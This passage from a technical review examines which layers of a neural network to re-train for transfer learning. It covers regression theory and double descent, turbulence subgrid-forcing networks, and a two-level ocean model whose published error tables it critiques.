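which is the regression formula with q = 1 and D = sin²θ. At 60 degrees the error can never fall below 0.75, and the base network's own error is only 1.

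Tahir and colleagues found a similar limit in two-layer ReLU networks. They pre-trained the networks on a function built from only some of the target function's 100 hidden units. The frozen features could not express part of the target function, and this part approximately predicted the sample size at which training from scratch became better than re-training the last layer.

Which layer has a low D depends on where the shift occurs. Lee and colleagues give two examples for a two-layer ReLU network without biases. In one, an invertible matrix A transforms the inputs but the correct outputs stay the same. Multiplying the first-layer weights by the inverse of A undoes this exactly. Re-training only the last layer can fail completely. For example, if A reverses the sign of every input and all hidden units were positive before, ReLU now sets them all to zero.

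In the other example, the inputs stay the same and every output is multiplied by t. Scaling the last layer by t is enough. Re-training only the first layer works if t is positive, because scaling the first layer by t has the same effect as scaling the last. It fails if t = −1 and the last-layer weights are all positive, because ReLU never produces the negative values that the output needs. Both examples concern what a layer can express given unlimited data, so they don't show how many samples it takes to find the right weights.

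### Double descent

The error predicted by the regression formula goes to infinity as the number of free coefficients, q, approaches the number of samples, n. Beyond that point, many settings of the coefficients fit the sample exactly, and gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting point. Dar and Baraniuk show that the error peaks at q = n and can fall again as q grows, a pattern known as double descent. The "double double" in their title refers to a second peak, which occurs when the base model has as many free coefficients as base samples.

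They start the free coefficients at zero. If the coefficients start at their base values instead, the same theorem gives, for q of at least n + 2,

excess error = D + (s + D) · n / (q − n − 1) + (1 − n/q) · B

where B is the squared difference in the freed coefficients. The last term arises because n samples determine only n of the q directions, and the remaining directions keep their base values. In the example with 100 coefficients, freeing all of them gives an error of 1.52 with 50 samples, 11.1 with 110 and 2.04 with 150. More data can therefore make full fine-tuning worse. Freeing the right 20 gives 0.86, 0.35 and 0.27, because 20 is well below n throughout.

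Tahir and colleagues derived the large-network version of this result for full fine-tuning of deep linear networks. When there are more samples than inputs, fine-tuning produces the same network as training from scratch. With fewer samples, fine-tuning beats training from scratch only if the angle between the base and target coefficients is below 60 degrees.

Transferred coefficients can partly replace free ones. Dar and Baraniuk calculated one case, with 120 coefficients and 20 target samples, in which 70 free coefficients plus 48 transferred ones did as well as 112 free ones. But the best set to transfer depended on which coefficients were free, on the true solution, and on how the two tasks were related. Dar and Baraniuk compare this sensitivity to the trial and error that transfer learning requires in deep networks.

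A base system less similar to the target can sometimes be better for transfer. A base model with more coefficients than samples underestimates its coefficients, so the best base system has larger true coefficients than the target. When 120 coefficients are fitted to 50 base samples and 8 of those coefficients are transferred, the best base system's true coefficients are about 2.2 times the target's. This effect should matter little when base data are plentiful.

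The peak depends on running least squares to the end with no penalty on large coefficients. *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose* (2021) points out that ridge regression, which adds such a penalty, can remove the peak. Stopping training early, as Subel and colleagues did, limits the fitting of noise in a similar way. Their network could also be on either side of the peak, because nobody knows how many independent samples their snapshots contain.

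### Why re-training the first layer can beat re-training both

In the regression formula, freezing helps because it reduces the number of free weights. Lee and colleagues prove that freezing can help even when it removes only one. Their network has a single linear hidden unit and predicts v(b·x), where b is the vector of first-layer weights and v is the one last-layer weight.

The theorem assumes that the same noise-free linear function is correct for both systems and that the base network predicts the base system perfectly. Half of the target inputs resemble base inputs, and the other half lie in new directions, perpendicular to all base inputs. There are enough target samples to cover every new direction, but fewer samples than base directions. Under these conditions, re-training b alone brings the target error to zero with high probability, while re-training b and v together leaves some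 error throughout training.

The first half of the proof uses the fact that the gradient for b is a combination of the sampled inputs, so b keeps its base value in any direction missing from the sample. Since v is frozen, the old predictions in those directions stay correct. The sample covers all the new directions, and fitting it exactly makes the predictions there correct too.

When v is also free, any change to it rescales the predictions in the base directions that the sample missed, where b cannot adjust. The error can therefore be zero only if v equals its base value. But gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − ‖b‖² constant, so if v returns to its base value, b must return to its old length, and its part in the new directions must have the length it had before any re-training. That length came from the random initial weights, so the probability that it is exactly the length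 needed for zero error is zero.

For example, let the correct output be x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and let the base system contain only x₁ and x₂. The base network has v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0). With v frozen, one target sample along x₃ is enough to re-train b to (1, 1, 1), which is correct everywhere. If v is also free, training ends with v ≈ 1.27 and b₃ ≈ 0.79. Their product is 1, so the prediction for x₃ is correct, but the predictions for x₁ and x₂ are 27% too large.

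Full fine-tuning still closes about 85% of the gap in this example. The theorem guarantees that some error remains, but that error may be small. It also proves only that such shifts exist. With noisy data, neither method would reach zero error.

The argument is hard to extend to deep networks because it relies on directions in which re-training changes nothing. In a ReLU network, an update that fits one input generally changes the output for many others. Convolution makes it even rarer for the data to leave a direction uncovered. Layer 2 of the turbulence network receives patches of 1,600 numbers (25 points in each of 64 channels), and the target snapshots supply millions of these patches, which may leave few directions uncovered even though they overlap. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about why re-training layer 2 worked in that network.

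### How full fine-tuning distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, used the same two facts, the unseen directions and the conserved quantity, to argue for freezing the first layer instead. They assume that the features are good and the last layer is new, as when a classifier gets new categories. The network is re-trained on a limited sample, then tested on inputs that include directions missing from that sample. Their argument matters for transfer between two systems when the target sample covers only part of the target system.

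Their network is linear, with k features computed from d inputs. The sampled inputs span fewer than d − k directions, and the test inputs cover all d. The features are within a distance ε of ideal ones, and the last layer starts from zero or random weights. At every moment of full fine-tuning, the test error then satisfies

√error ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here σ is the smallest mean square of the test inputs in any direction, and w is the vector of correct coefficients. The largest principal angle between the directions that the features use and those missing from the sample is θ, and φ measures how far the starting last layer is from the ideal one. The theorem requires cos θ to be positive.

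With perfect features, ε is zero, and the lower bound on full fine-tuning's error is positive as long as φ is positive. Re-training only the last layer then has no error, if the sample covers its own distribution and the angles meet mild conditions. The bound applies throughout training, so stopping full fine-tuning early doesn't avoid the error.

The proof starts from the missing directions, where the features never change. Predictions there can be right only if the last layer gets close to its ideal weights. Because it starts far from them, it has to change a lot, and the conserved quantity then forces the features in the sampled directions to change too. These changed features no longer fit the ideal last layer, so either the sampled or the missing directions end up with errors.

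In another small example, nearly the reverse of the previous one, the correct output is x₁ + x₂, b = (1, 1) is already correct, v starts at zero, and the sample contains only x₁. Re-training v alone gives v = 1, which is right for both inputs. Re-training everything gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The prediction is then right for x₁ but 21% too small for x₂, because v is below 1 and b₂ is still 1.

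If v had started at 1, training would not have changed any weights. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose training the last layer first and then the whole network. They prove that this keeps the error at zero when the features are perfect, but they have no such guarantee for imperfect features. Imperfect features also weaken the case for freezing, because full fine-tuning then does better within the sampled directions than re-training only the last layer, which cannot fit even the sample.

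The result requires a new last layer, but the turbulence network keeps its old one. If that layer is already close to ideal, φ is near zero and the bound is uninformative. Lee and colleagues' theorem fits such a case better because it assumes the last layer is already right.

The contrast between changed and unchanged features is much weaker in deep networks than in the theory. Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of an image classifier and found an average distance of 0.0188 for images from the training distribution and 0.0167 for images from a different one. In the linear model, features in a direction missing from the training data would not move at all. Accuracy on most of their image datasets followed the predicted pattern, but this small difference in distance is weak evidence that distortion was the cause.

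### What newer theories add

Penalising weights for moving away from their base values is a middle option between freezing them and training them freely. *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit* (2024) analyses such a penalty on the first layer. When the two tasks shared most features, a stronger penalty always lowered the test loss, so freezing was best. When they shared only half, freezing was no better than training from scratch, and a moderate penalty gave a slight improvement.

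*Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a penalty for each layer from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. The penalty grows with how far the layer's weights move and how sensitive the predictions are to them. Freezing a layer that has settled removes its later penalties and so lowers the bound, but only if the other layers' updates stay the same. In practice, those layers may have to move further to compensate, and reducing the bound on the gap between training and new data doesn't guarantee a lower error.

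The number of features used by a re-trained last layer can also be adjusted. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) model the features as the directions in which unlabelled data vary most, and calculate how many of them a regression should use. It should use only a small share when there is plenty of unlabelled data but few target samples, and nearly all when there are many target samples, in line with the regression formula. It should also use nearly all when both kinds of data are scarce, because the leading directions are then estimated too poorly to rely on.

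Tests on the Pythia language models only partly matched these predictions. With 2,000 labelled examples of a sentiment task, models pre-trained for longer did best with fewer directions. With about 100 examples, the best number of directions was high again. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between the task and the leading directions. In the regression formula, dropping directions would have raised D by more than it reduced the estimation error.

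All these results take the base network's features as given. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows that the base network's initial weights, before pretraining, also matter. In the paper's model, each input has its own first-layer weight and last-layer weight, and its coefficient is their product. Two base networks can have the same coefficients, and so make identical predictions, but split each product differently between the layers.

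When all layers are then re-trained on a small sample, many solutions fit, and the split of initial weight sizes between layers affects which one training finds. The split determines how strongly re-training favours inputs that the base network already used, and whether the network relies on a few inputs or many. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network reuse old inputs while selecting among them, which works best when the target task needs only some of the inputs that the base task used. Anguita and colleagues found that the same initial settings affected fine-tuning in image networks and small transformers. Their theory doesn't cover frozen layers, but it implies that a base network's accuracy alone cannot predict how well it will adapt.

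## Two-dimensional turbulence: re-training one layer at a time

Theory cannot yet determine which layer of a deep nonlinear network to re-train, so Subel and colleagues re-trained each hidden layer of their turbulence network separately for three pairs of flows. Layer 2, the first hidden layer, was the best single layer to re-train for all three pairs. The evidence for this result is stronger than the evidence for their explanation of it or for their method of choosing layers in advance.

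### The task and the three pairs of flows

The simulated fluid is two-dimensional and fills a square that wraps around at the edges. Two maps describe it: the vorticity ω, which is how fast the fluid spins at each point, and the stream function ψ, which gives the direction and speed of the flow. The vorticity changes according to

∂ω/∂t + N(ω, ψ) = (1/Re) ∇²ω − f − rω

N(ω, ψ) is the transport of vorticity by the flow. The first term on the right is viscous smoothing, f is a steady stirring force with a chosen wavenumber, and rω is drag. A higher Reynolds number, Re, means weaker viscosity, which allows smaller eddies to survive.

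The subgrid forcing exists because N multiplies the velocity by the slope of the vorticity, and the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. Suppose that one half of a coarse grid cell has a velocity of 1 and a slope of 1, and the other half has 3 and 3. The true average of the product is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A coarse simulation contains only the two averages, 2 and 2, and multiplies them to get 4. The network has to supply the difference,

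subgrid forcing = N(smoothed ω, smoothed ψ) − smoothed N(ω, ψ)

which is −1 in this example. The fine simulations that supply the correct values have 512 to 2,048 grid points on each side, against 128 in the coarse simulation.

| Pair | Base system | Target system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decaying to forced | Re 32,000, no stirring or drag | Re 10,000, stirring at wavenumber 4, drag |
| Higher Reynolds number | Re 1,000, stirring at wavenumber 4, drag | Re 100,000, otherwise the same |
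| Larger-scale forcing | Re 20,000, stirring at wavenumber 25, drag | Stirring at wavenumber 4, otherwise the same |

A decaying flow starts with random eddies and dies down because nothing stirs it. Going from decaying to forced turbulence changes the subgrid forcing at both large and small scales, and the base network's generalisation gap is largest for this pair. Raising the Reynolds number changes the subgrid forcing mostly at small scales. Stirring at wavenumber 4 instead of 25 adds large-scale structure to the subgrid forcing and leaves its small scales about the same.

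In the forced flows, the snapshots are 1,000 time steps apart so that they are only weakly correlated. A full training set of 2,000 snapshots takes about two million steps of the fine simulation. Transfer learning needs only 200 target snapshots, or about 200,000 steps, but even these can take a lot of computation at a Reynolds number of 100,000.

### Results by layer

Subel and colleagues tested each network offline and online. In the offline test, they calculated the correlation between predicted and true subgrid forcing over 100 stored test snapshots. In the online test, they ran the network inside the coarse simulation, where each prediction alters the flow and therefore the network's next input. They compared its kinetic energy at each wavenumber with that of the fine simulation.

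They re-trained each hidden layer alone, each pair of hidden layers, and each set of three. With nine hidden layers, this makes 9 + 36 + 84 = 129 combinations for each pair of flows.

| | Decaying to forced | Higher Reynolds number | Larger-scale forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single layer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst single layer | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Offline accuracy in deeper layers | Falls substantially | No steady trend | Falls |
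| Online result, best layer | Small gap left above wavenumber 40 | Gap closed | Gap closed |
| Online result, worst layer | As poor as the base network | Noticeably worse than layer 2 | Slightly worse than layer 2 |

Re-training layer 2 alone was enough for the best offline accuracy in the Reynolds-number and forcing pairs. In the decaying-to-forced pair, re-training layers 2 and 5 together worked best. It also removed the online discrepancy that remained above wavenumber 40, near the coarse grid's limit of 64, when only layer 2 was re-trained. With these choices of layers, the adapted networks did almost as well online as target-trained networks that used ten times as many target snapshots.

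Re-training layer 10 closed practically none of the online gap in the decaying-to-forced pair, but nearly all of it in the forcing pair. In the forcing pair, it did so despite giving the lowest offline accuracy of any layer.

The error bars show variation between test snapshots and between segments of the simulations, not between networks trained from different random weights. Repeating the training with different random weights might therefore change the order of layers with similar scores, such as layers 2 and 10 in the online test of the forcing pair. The failure of layer 10 in the decaying-to-forced pair is much less likely to be due to chance.

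The main results don't include full fine-tuning or networks trained from scratch on the same 200 target snapshots. So they show which layers are best to re-train, but not whether freezing the others is better than re-training everything.

### Earlier studies that re-trained deep layers

The success of re-training layer 2 was surprising because the same research group had already had good results from re-training the deepest layers. The group had chosen those layers based on a common argument from image classification that shallow layers learn general features and deep layers learn features specific to the training data, so new data should mainly require changing the deep layers.

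The group's first transfer study used the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that imitates how large and small scales interact in the atmosphere. In *Data-driven super-parameterization using deep learning*, Chattopadhyay, Subel and Hassanzadeh (2020) increased the forcing of this system from 20 to 24. They re-trained the base network on 10,000 target samples, 1% of the original number, and did not mention freezing any layers. Re-training closed the gaps that had appeared in short-term forecasts. Starting from the base weights clearly helped, because networks trained from random weights on the same 10,000 samples did very poorly.

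In *Data-driven subgrid-scale modeling of forced Burgers turbulence using deep learning*, Subel, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) studied a one-dimensional flow with moving shocks. They re-trained the last two layers of a network for a Reynolds number ten times higher. Predictions improved somewhat with 500 to 5,000 samples from the target flow, and a lot with 10,000. With 50,000 samples, a tenth of the number used in the original training, the adapted network was about as accurate as one trained directly on the target flow.

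The closest predecessor is a study of decaying two-dimensional turbulence by Guan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), *Stable a posteriori LES of 2D turbulence using convolutional neural networks*. They trained a 10-layer network on 50,000 snapshots at a Reynolds number of 8,000, then re-trained its last two layers on 500 snapshots at 32,000 or 64,000. Online, the adapted networks were as accurate as networks trained on 50,000 target snapshots. Re-training the last four layers worked about equally well. The method also worked at a Reynolds number of 128,000, but there they doubled the grid resolution and added a new first layer, which they also trained. That result therefore doesn't show how well re-training only the deep layers would have worked.

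In the same study, a network trained from scratch on 500 snapshots of a flow at a Reynolds number of 32,000 reached a correlation of 0.78, and the simulations that used it blew up. When the network instead started from the base network's weights and was re-trained on 500 snapshots of the same flow, the simulations were stable and accurate.

However, physical constraints might greatly reduce the data needed to train from scratch. In a 2021 talk, Hassanzadeh, Guan and colleagues (*Data-Driven Subgrid-Scale Modeling*) reported that a network trained with such constraints performed as well with 50 snapshots as with 2,000. If the same were true of the target flows, 200 snapshots might be enough without a base network. Subel and colleagues note that constraints help only if they hold in both systems, and that one could combine them with transfer learning.

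These earlier results with deep layers don't contradict the later ones. When Guan and colleagues raised the Reynolds number, the base network's energy spectrum was wrong mainly at the highest wavenumbers, near the limit of the grid. The decaying and forced systems, by contrast, differ at every scale. Re-training deep layers may be enough for a shift at small scales but not for one that includes large scales.

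The earlier studies also help explain why offline and online results can disagree. In the decaying flow, a network with an offline correlation of 0.90 sometimes produced noisy, unphysical flows online, while one with 0.92 was always stable. Guan and colleagues suspected that the less accurate network did not capture the transfer of energy from small eddies to large ones well enough.

Conversely, some models in the Lorenz 96 study reproduced the long-run distribution of the variables well even though their short-term forecasts failed to generalise. A kinetic energy spectrum is also a long-run average, and two networks can produce the same spectrum while differing in how accurately they predict individual snapshots. This may partly explain why layer 10 did so well online in the forcing pair.

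### New low-pass filters in layer 2

Subel and colleagues attribute the ranking of the layers to the spatial scales that each layer can change. The subgrid forcing differs at large scales in all three pairs, so the adapted network's output has to change at low wavenumbers. To see which layers could make this change, they looked at the activations of layer 10, the last hidden layer, averaged over its channels.

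Re-training layer 2 changed these activations at most wavenumbers, including the lowest. Re-training layer 10 had a much narrower effect. The average hardly changed at any wavenumber in the decaying-to-forced pair, or below wavenumber 10 in the other two pairs.

The changes in the kernels seem to fit this pattern. The base networks' kernels were a mixture of low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and Gabor filters. In all three pairs, re-training layer 2 turned a few nearly inactive kernels into clear low-pass filters. The only exception among the four most-changed kernels in each pair was a more complex kernel in the decaying-to-forced pair, which changed the ReLU mask.

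Re-training layer 10 mostly turned inactive or complex kernels into new complex ones, some of which were band-pass or high-pass filters. Subel and colleagues traced the effect of one new high-pass kernel and found that it changed the activations mainly at small scales. They conclude that re-training layer 10 fails because the layer doesn't learn new low-pass filters, which they consider especially important just before the linear output layer.

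This account doesn't explain why layer 10 failed to learn such filters. Its kernels have 25 weights, like those of layer 2, so both layers can represent the same low-pass filters. There may be no setting of layer 10 that works, because its inputs from the frozen layers no longer contain the necessary information in a usable form. In that case, D in the regression formula would be high for layer 10. Alternatively, a good setting may exist that training didn't find. Re-training layer 10 on plentiful target data from several starting points would help distinguish between these explanations.

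It is also unclear whether the new filters reflect the difference between the two systems. Layer 2 again learned low-pass filters when the Reynolds number was higher, even though the subgrid forcing changed mostly at small scales, which might have been expected to produce high-pass filters. Layer 2 may tend to learn low-pass filters whatever the shift. The layers after it could still turn changes at large scales into changes at small scales, because ReLU mixes wavenumbers.

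The forcing pair is the hardest to reconcile with the account. In this pair, the subgrid forcing changed almost entirely at large scales, which re-training layer 10 didn't affect. By that account, re-training layer 10 should have failed, and it did give the lowest offline accuracy, but it closed nearly all of the gap online.

A possible explanation is that the online test depended more on small scales, since the gap in kinetic energy was widest above wavenumber 10. Re-training layer 10 changed the activations above wavenumber 10 in the forcing pair, where it worked online, but barely changed them in the decaying-to-forced pair, where it failed. This would also explain why re-training deep layers worked in the earlier studies, which tested their networks online. It is still a guess, because it rests on a few cases and because large and small eddies constantly affect each other in a running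 simulation.

### Lazy training or sparse changes

Subel and colleagues write that transfer learning in their network occurs in the "lazy training regime", in which only a small number of kernels change significantly. They take the term from a 2019 paper by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, but it usually means something different. In lazy training, all the weights stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the network f behaves like its linear approximation:

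f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

Very large networks can fit their data through tiny changes to many weights, because those changes add up. A nearly inactive kernel that becomes a clear low-pass filter, however, has changed a lot relative to its old weights, and the change is concentrated in a few kernels rather than spread thinly over all of them.

The layer as a whole may still have changed very little. Suppose that all 4,096 kernels have a norm of 1 and that four of them change by 1 each. The relative change of the whole layer is then √4 / √4,096, or about 3%, even though four kernels have changed by 100%. A small total change doesn't guarantee that the linear approximation is accurate.

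When only one layer is re-trained, lazy training can be judged more directly by whether the ReLU masks change. As long as they don't, the network's output is exactly a linear function of that layer's weights plus a constant. The linear approximation can therefore fail only if re-training changes which activations are positive. The mask played a significant part only in the decaying-to-forced pair, so it is doubtful that re-training was lazy in the usual sense there, but that description might roughly fit the other two pairs.

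One could test this by comparing the adapted network's output with the linear approximation calculated from the base network's gradients. Without such a test, "sparse" describes the changes in the kernels better than "lazy".

### Choosing a layer before re-training

Testing 129 combinations of layers takes a lot of computing, especially if each one needs an online test. Subel and colleagues therefore propose using loss landscapes to find promising layers without re-training any of them:

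1. Choose a layer, or a set of layers, in the base network. Its weights and biases form a long vector θ.
2. Draw two random directions v₁ and v₂ in the space of these weights and biases, and scale them using the norm of θ.
3. Replace θ with θ + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂, for many values of δ₁ and δ₂ between −2 and 2, and leave all other layers unchanged.
4. Calculate the loss on target data each time and plot it as a surface over δ₁ and δ₂.

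They also tried a version in which v₁ and v₂ are the directions in which the loss curves upwards most strongly. These are the top two eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

Subel and colleagues recommend re-training layers whose loss surfaces are smooth and low, because gradient descent should converge more easily there. The surfaces for layer 2, or for layers 2 and 5 in the decaying-to-forced pair, were smooth and much lower than those for the deepest layers. The training loss also fell faster when they re-trained layer 2 than when they re-trained layer 6 or 10.

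All the surfaces for a given pair have the same height in the centre, where δ₁ and δ₂ are zero and the network is the base network. A lower surface therefore means that random changes to that layer do less damage, but not that the right change would improve the predictions. If a layer had no effect on the output, its surface would be perfectly smooth and would never rise above the base network's loss, but re-training the layer would be useless.

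Two random directions also reveal little about the path that re-training will take. Layer 2 has 102,464 weights and biases, so the cosine between a random direction and the direction of re-training is typically only about 1/320. The Hessian version instead uses the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, but these need not lead to a much lower loss.

Plotting a loss landscape doesn't always take less computation than re-training a layer to test it. Re-training one layer for 50 epochs on 200 snapshots takes 10,000 forward and backward passes. Computing the loss on all 200 snapshots at each point of a 21-by-21 grid takes 88,200 forward passes. Loss landscapes save computation only if they use fewer points or snapshots, or if they help to avoid online tests.

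The published comparison is between layers that had already done well and the deepest layers. Including layer 7 in the Reynolds-number pair, where it did worse than layer 10, would have been more informative. If layer 7 also had a less favourable surface than layer 10, this would be evidence that the method detects more than a layer's depth.

Subel and colleagues also relate the speed of re-training to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. Because layer 2 converged quickly and layer 10 slowly, they suggest that layer 2 was learning the large scales and layer 10 the small ones. This agrees with the kernel spectra but adds little independent evidence, because a layer can converge quickly for other reasons. Spectral bias is also mainly about how the output varies as the input changes, rather than how a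 map varies across space.

### The four-step framework and its tests

Subel and colleagues combine their analyses into a procedure for other systems:

1. Compare the spectra of the inputs and outputs in the base and target systems to find the scales at which they differ.
2. Compute loss landscapes for different choices of layers, using target data. It may also help to cluster the base network's kernel spectra and check whether they are recognisable filters.
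3. Re-train the most promising layers. Check whether the activations of those layers and of the last hidden layer have changed at the scales found in step 1.
4. Look at the spectra of the most-changed kernels and check that the new filters act on those scales.

Steps 3 and 4 can only check a choice of layer after re-training, so any guidance has to come from steps 1 and 2. To identify a layer from the scales at which two systems differ, one would also need to know which layers learn which scales well. Subel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete theory of this, but their results suggest that shallow layers are better at learning large scales.

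Three pairs of flows are not enough to validate the framework, particularly since Subel and colleagues developed it from those same pairs. Layer 2, the first hidden layer, was the best one to re-train in all three. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since a random choice among nine hidden layers would pick layer 2 all three times only once in 729 attempts. But always re-training layer 2 would have worked just as well, without computing any spectra or landscapes. A much better test would be whether the framework can identify the best layer before any re-training in a case where that layer is not layer 2.

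Subel and colleagues say that some or all of their findings are probably specific to these flows, this network design and this application. In the 2021 talk, Hassanzadeh and colleagues expected that, in other cases, the best layer to re-train would depend on how the base and target systems differ, and possibly on the network's design.

The group has since applied the framework to other flows. *Explainable transfer learning for generalizable subgrid-scale modeling*, a conference abstract from December 2022, covers two-dimensional turbulence, a two-layer model of large-scale flows in the atmosphere and ocean, and Rayleigh-Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below. It reports that the shallowest layers were "often" the best to re-train but doesn't describe the exceptions, which would be the most useful cases for testing the framework.

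Convection is a harder test of the spectral analysis because the flow near the heated bottom differs from the flow in the middle, so Fourier waves don't suit the vertical direction. Guan therefore used Chebyshev polynomials, a set of curves suited to domains with boundaries, in *Explainable transfer learning for data-driven closure modeling of Rayleigh-Benard turbulence across parameters*. Adapted with less than 5% as much data as the original training used, the network gave stable and accurate simulations of a different convective flow. Neither this abstract nor a 2023 one on the same problem, *Explainable transfer learning for stable and generalizable data-driven LES*, gives results by layer. The two abstracts support re-training for convection, but not the claim that the framework can pick the right layer.

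## Ocean eddies and jets: re-training with 2% and 10% of the data

Darman and colleagues re-trained layer 2, the best single layer to re-train in the turbulence study, in a similar network for a simplified ocean with two levels of water that can form long jets. With 2% of the target data, the adapted networks came close to the target-trained ones and matched them in one flow. But much of the base network's error was in the strength of its predictions rather than their pattern, and correcting strength can take less work than re-training a hidden layer.

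The full paper is a preprint from April 2025. Darman and colleagues also gave a talk on the work to the American Physical Society, using the same abstract.

### The model ocean and its four flows

The model ocean is a square 1,000 km wide that wraps around at the edges. It has two levels of water, a lighter one on top of a denser one. On a rotating planet, large currents flow almost at right angles to the pressure differences that drive them. The quasi-geostrophic equations use this balance to describe each level by a single map, its potential vorticity q:

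q₁ = ∇²ψ₁ − (f₀²/g′H₁)(ψ₁ − ψ₂)

q₂ = ∇²ψ₂ + (f₀²/g′H₂)(ψ₁ − ψ₂)

The first term is the spin of the water, calculated from the stream function ψ. The second measures how far the boundary between the levels has moved up or down, which stretches the water in one level and squashes it in the other. H₁ and H₂ are the average thicknesses of the levels, f₀ is the strength of the planet's rotation, and g′ is gravity scaled down for the small difference in density between the levels.

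The upper level moves over the lower one at a fixed average speed. Small disturbances draw energy from this difference in speed and grow into eddies, while drag from the sea floor slows the lower level. The size of the eddies depends on a length called the deformation radius, and a simulation needs more than two grid points per radius to represent them. For a radius of 20 km, the fine grid of 256 by 256 points has about five grid points per radius, but the coarse grid of 64 by 64 has 1.3.

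Case 0, the base system, has eddies with no preferred direction. Case 1 has a larger deformation radius and therefore larger eddies. Cases 2 and 3 differ from the base system in drag, in the relative thickness of the levels and in how the rotation effect varies with latitude. These changes turn the eddies into east–west jets, and the number of jets differs between the two cases. All three target systems differ from the base system at both large and small scales.

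To calculate the subgrid forcing, Darman and colleagues started the fine and coarse models from the same state and advanced both by one step of an hour:

subgrid forcing = smoothed (rate of change of q in the fine model) − rate of change of smoothed q in the coarse model

This difference includes the effect of unresolved eddies and also any difference in numerical damping between the two models.

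The network has nine convolutional layers with 5 by 5 kernels and 64 channels in each hidden layer. Its inputs are the two velocity components at both levels, and its outputs are the subgrid forcing at each level. It has 726,400 weights, 14% of them in layer 2. Each base or target-trained network was trained on 40,000 samples for 100 epochs. The adapted networks were re-trained on either 800 samples (2% of the target data) or 4,000 samples (10%).

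### How much of the gap closed

The gaps were largest at the lower level. The table gives the scores there, with the fraction of the generalisation gap that re-training closed.

| Lower level | Base | Adapted, 2% | Adapted, 10% | Target-trained | Gap closed (2%, 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, Case 1 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.991 | No gap |
| Correlation, Case 2 | 0.634 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.923 | 89%, 90% |
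| Correlation, Case 3 | 0.835 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 77%, 82% |
| Error, Case 1 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 106%, 106% |
| Error, Case 2 | 1.36 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 87%, 88% |
| Error, Case 3 | 1.12 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 81%, 85% |
| Spectrum error, Case 1 | 2.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 103%, 103% |
| Spectrum error, Case 2 | 5.29 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 95%, 95% |
| Spectrum error, Case 3 | 6.68 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 95%, 95% |

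At the upper level, every network, including the base network, had a correlation between 0.93 and 0.95 in every case. The base network's error there was still too high, at 0.88 in Case 1 against 0.58 for the target-trained network. Re-training with 2% of the data removed that gap.

Re-training with 10% of the target data instead of 2% made little difference. At the upper level of Case 2, the error rose slightly, from 0.53 to 0.55, and the spectrum error rose from 1.65 to 2.10, although Darman and colleagues write that the error falls consistently as re-training uses more data. Both increases are within the published uncertainties, as is the improvement in correlation at the lower level.

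A shortage of target data is a doubtful explanation for the remaining gap in the jets. The share of the variance that a prediction leaves unexplained is about 1 − correlation². At the lower level of Case 2, this share was 0.058 higher for the network adapted with 2% of the data than for the target-trained network, and 0.051 higher with 10%. In the regression formula, the part of the error due to having few samples would shrink by roughly four fifths when the sample grows fivefold. The excess shrank by only an eighth in Case 2 and by about a quarter in Case 3.

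It is more likely that the frozen layers limit the accuracy, because no choice of weights in layer 2 alone is good enough. This is not certain, since the formula strictly applies only to linear regression and the uncertainties are large. Re-training a second layer on the same samples would be a good test, especially since re-training layers 2 and 5 together worked better than re-training layer 2 alone in the hardest pair of turbulent flows.

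### Errors in strength and errors in pattern

In Case 1 the base network had a near-perfect correlation but a large error. The connection between the two measures is simple if the true and predicted maps both average to zero. Let r be the correlation and a the strength of the predictions divided by the strength of the truth, where strength means the standard deviation. Then

(relative error)² = 1 + a² − 2ar

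Rescaling the predictions changes only a. The error is lowest at a = r, where it equals √(1 − r²).

The published errors also don't match this formula. A network trained to minimise the squared error should have a ≈ r. For the target-trained network at the lower level of Case 2, the correlation of 0.923 then implies a relative error of 0.38, but the published table gives 0.61. For every network trained or re-trained on target data, at both levels, the published error is between 1.55 and 1.65 times the expected one. The paper's definition seems to be missing a constant factor.

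The column headings don't include that factor. The errors and the correlations are both headed "×10²", and a correlation of 92.3 means 0.923. By the same reading, an error of 0.61 would mean 0.0061, which is impossible for a network whose correlation is only 0.923.

The spectrum errors have a different inconsistency. The paper defines them as relative differences, which have no units, but the table headings give scales of 10⁻¹² for the upper level and 10⁻¹⁴ for the lower. The base network's values also go up to 6.68, but a spectrum that is too weak can't have a relative error above 1. The table probably contains absolute differences. If so, the spectrum error mostly reflects the wavenumbers where the forcing is strongest, and closing 95% of it is little evidence of improvement at other wavenumbers.

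Neither problem affects the fractions of the gap closed, because a constant factor cancels when one gap is divided by another. The factor does affect whether the predictions appear too strong or too weak. If the published error of 1.36 were correct, then at a correlation of 0.634 the predictions would have to be at least 27% too strong, because weaker ones could not have a relative error above 1. But Darman and colleagues report that the predictions were too weak. Dividing the published errors by about 1.6 removes the contradiction.

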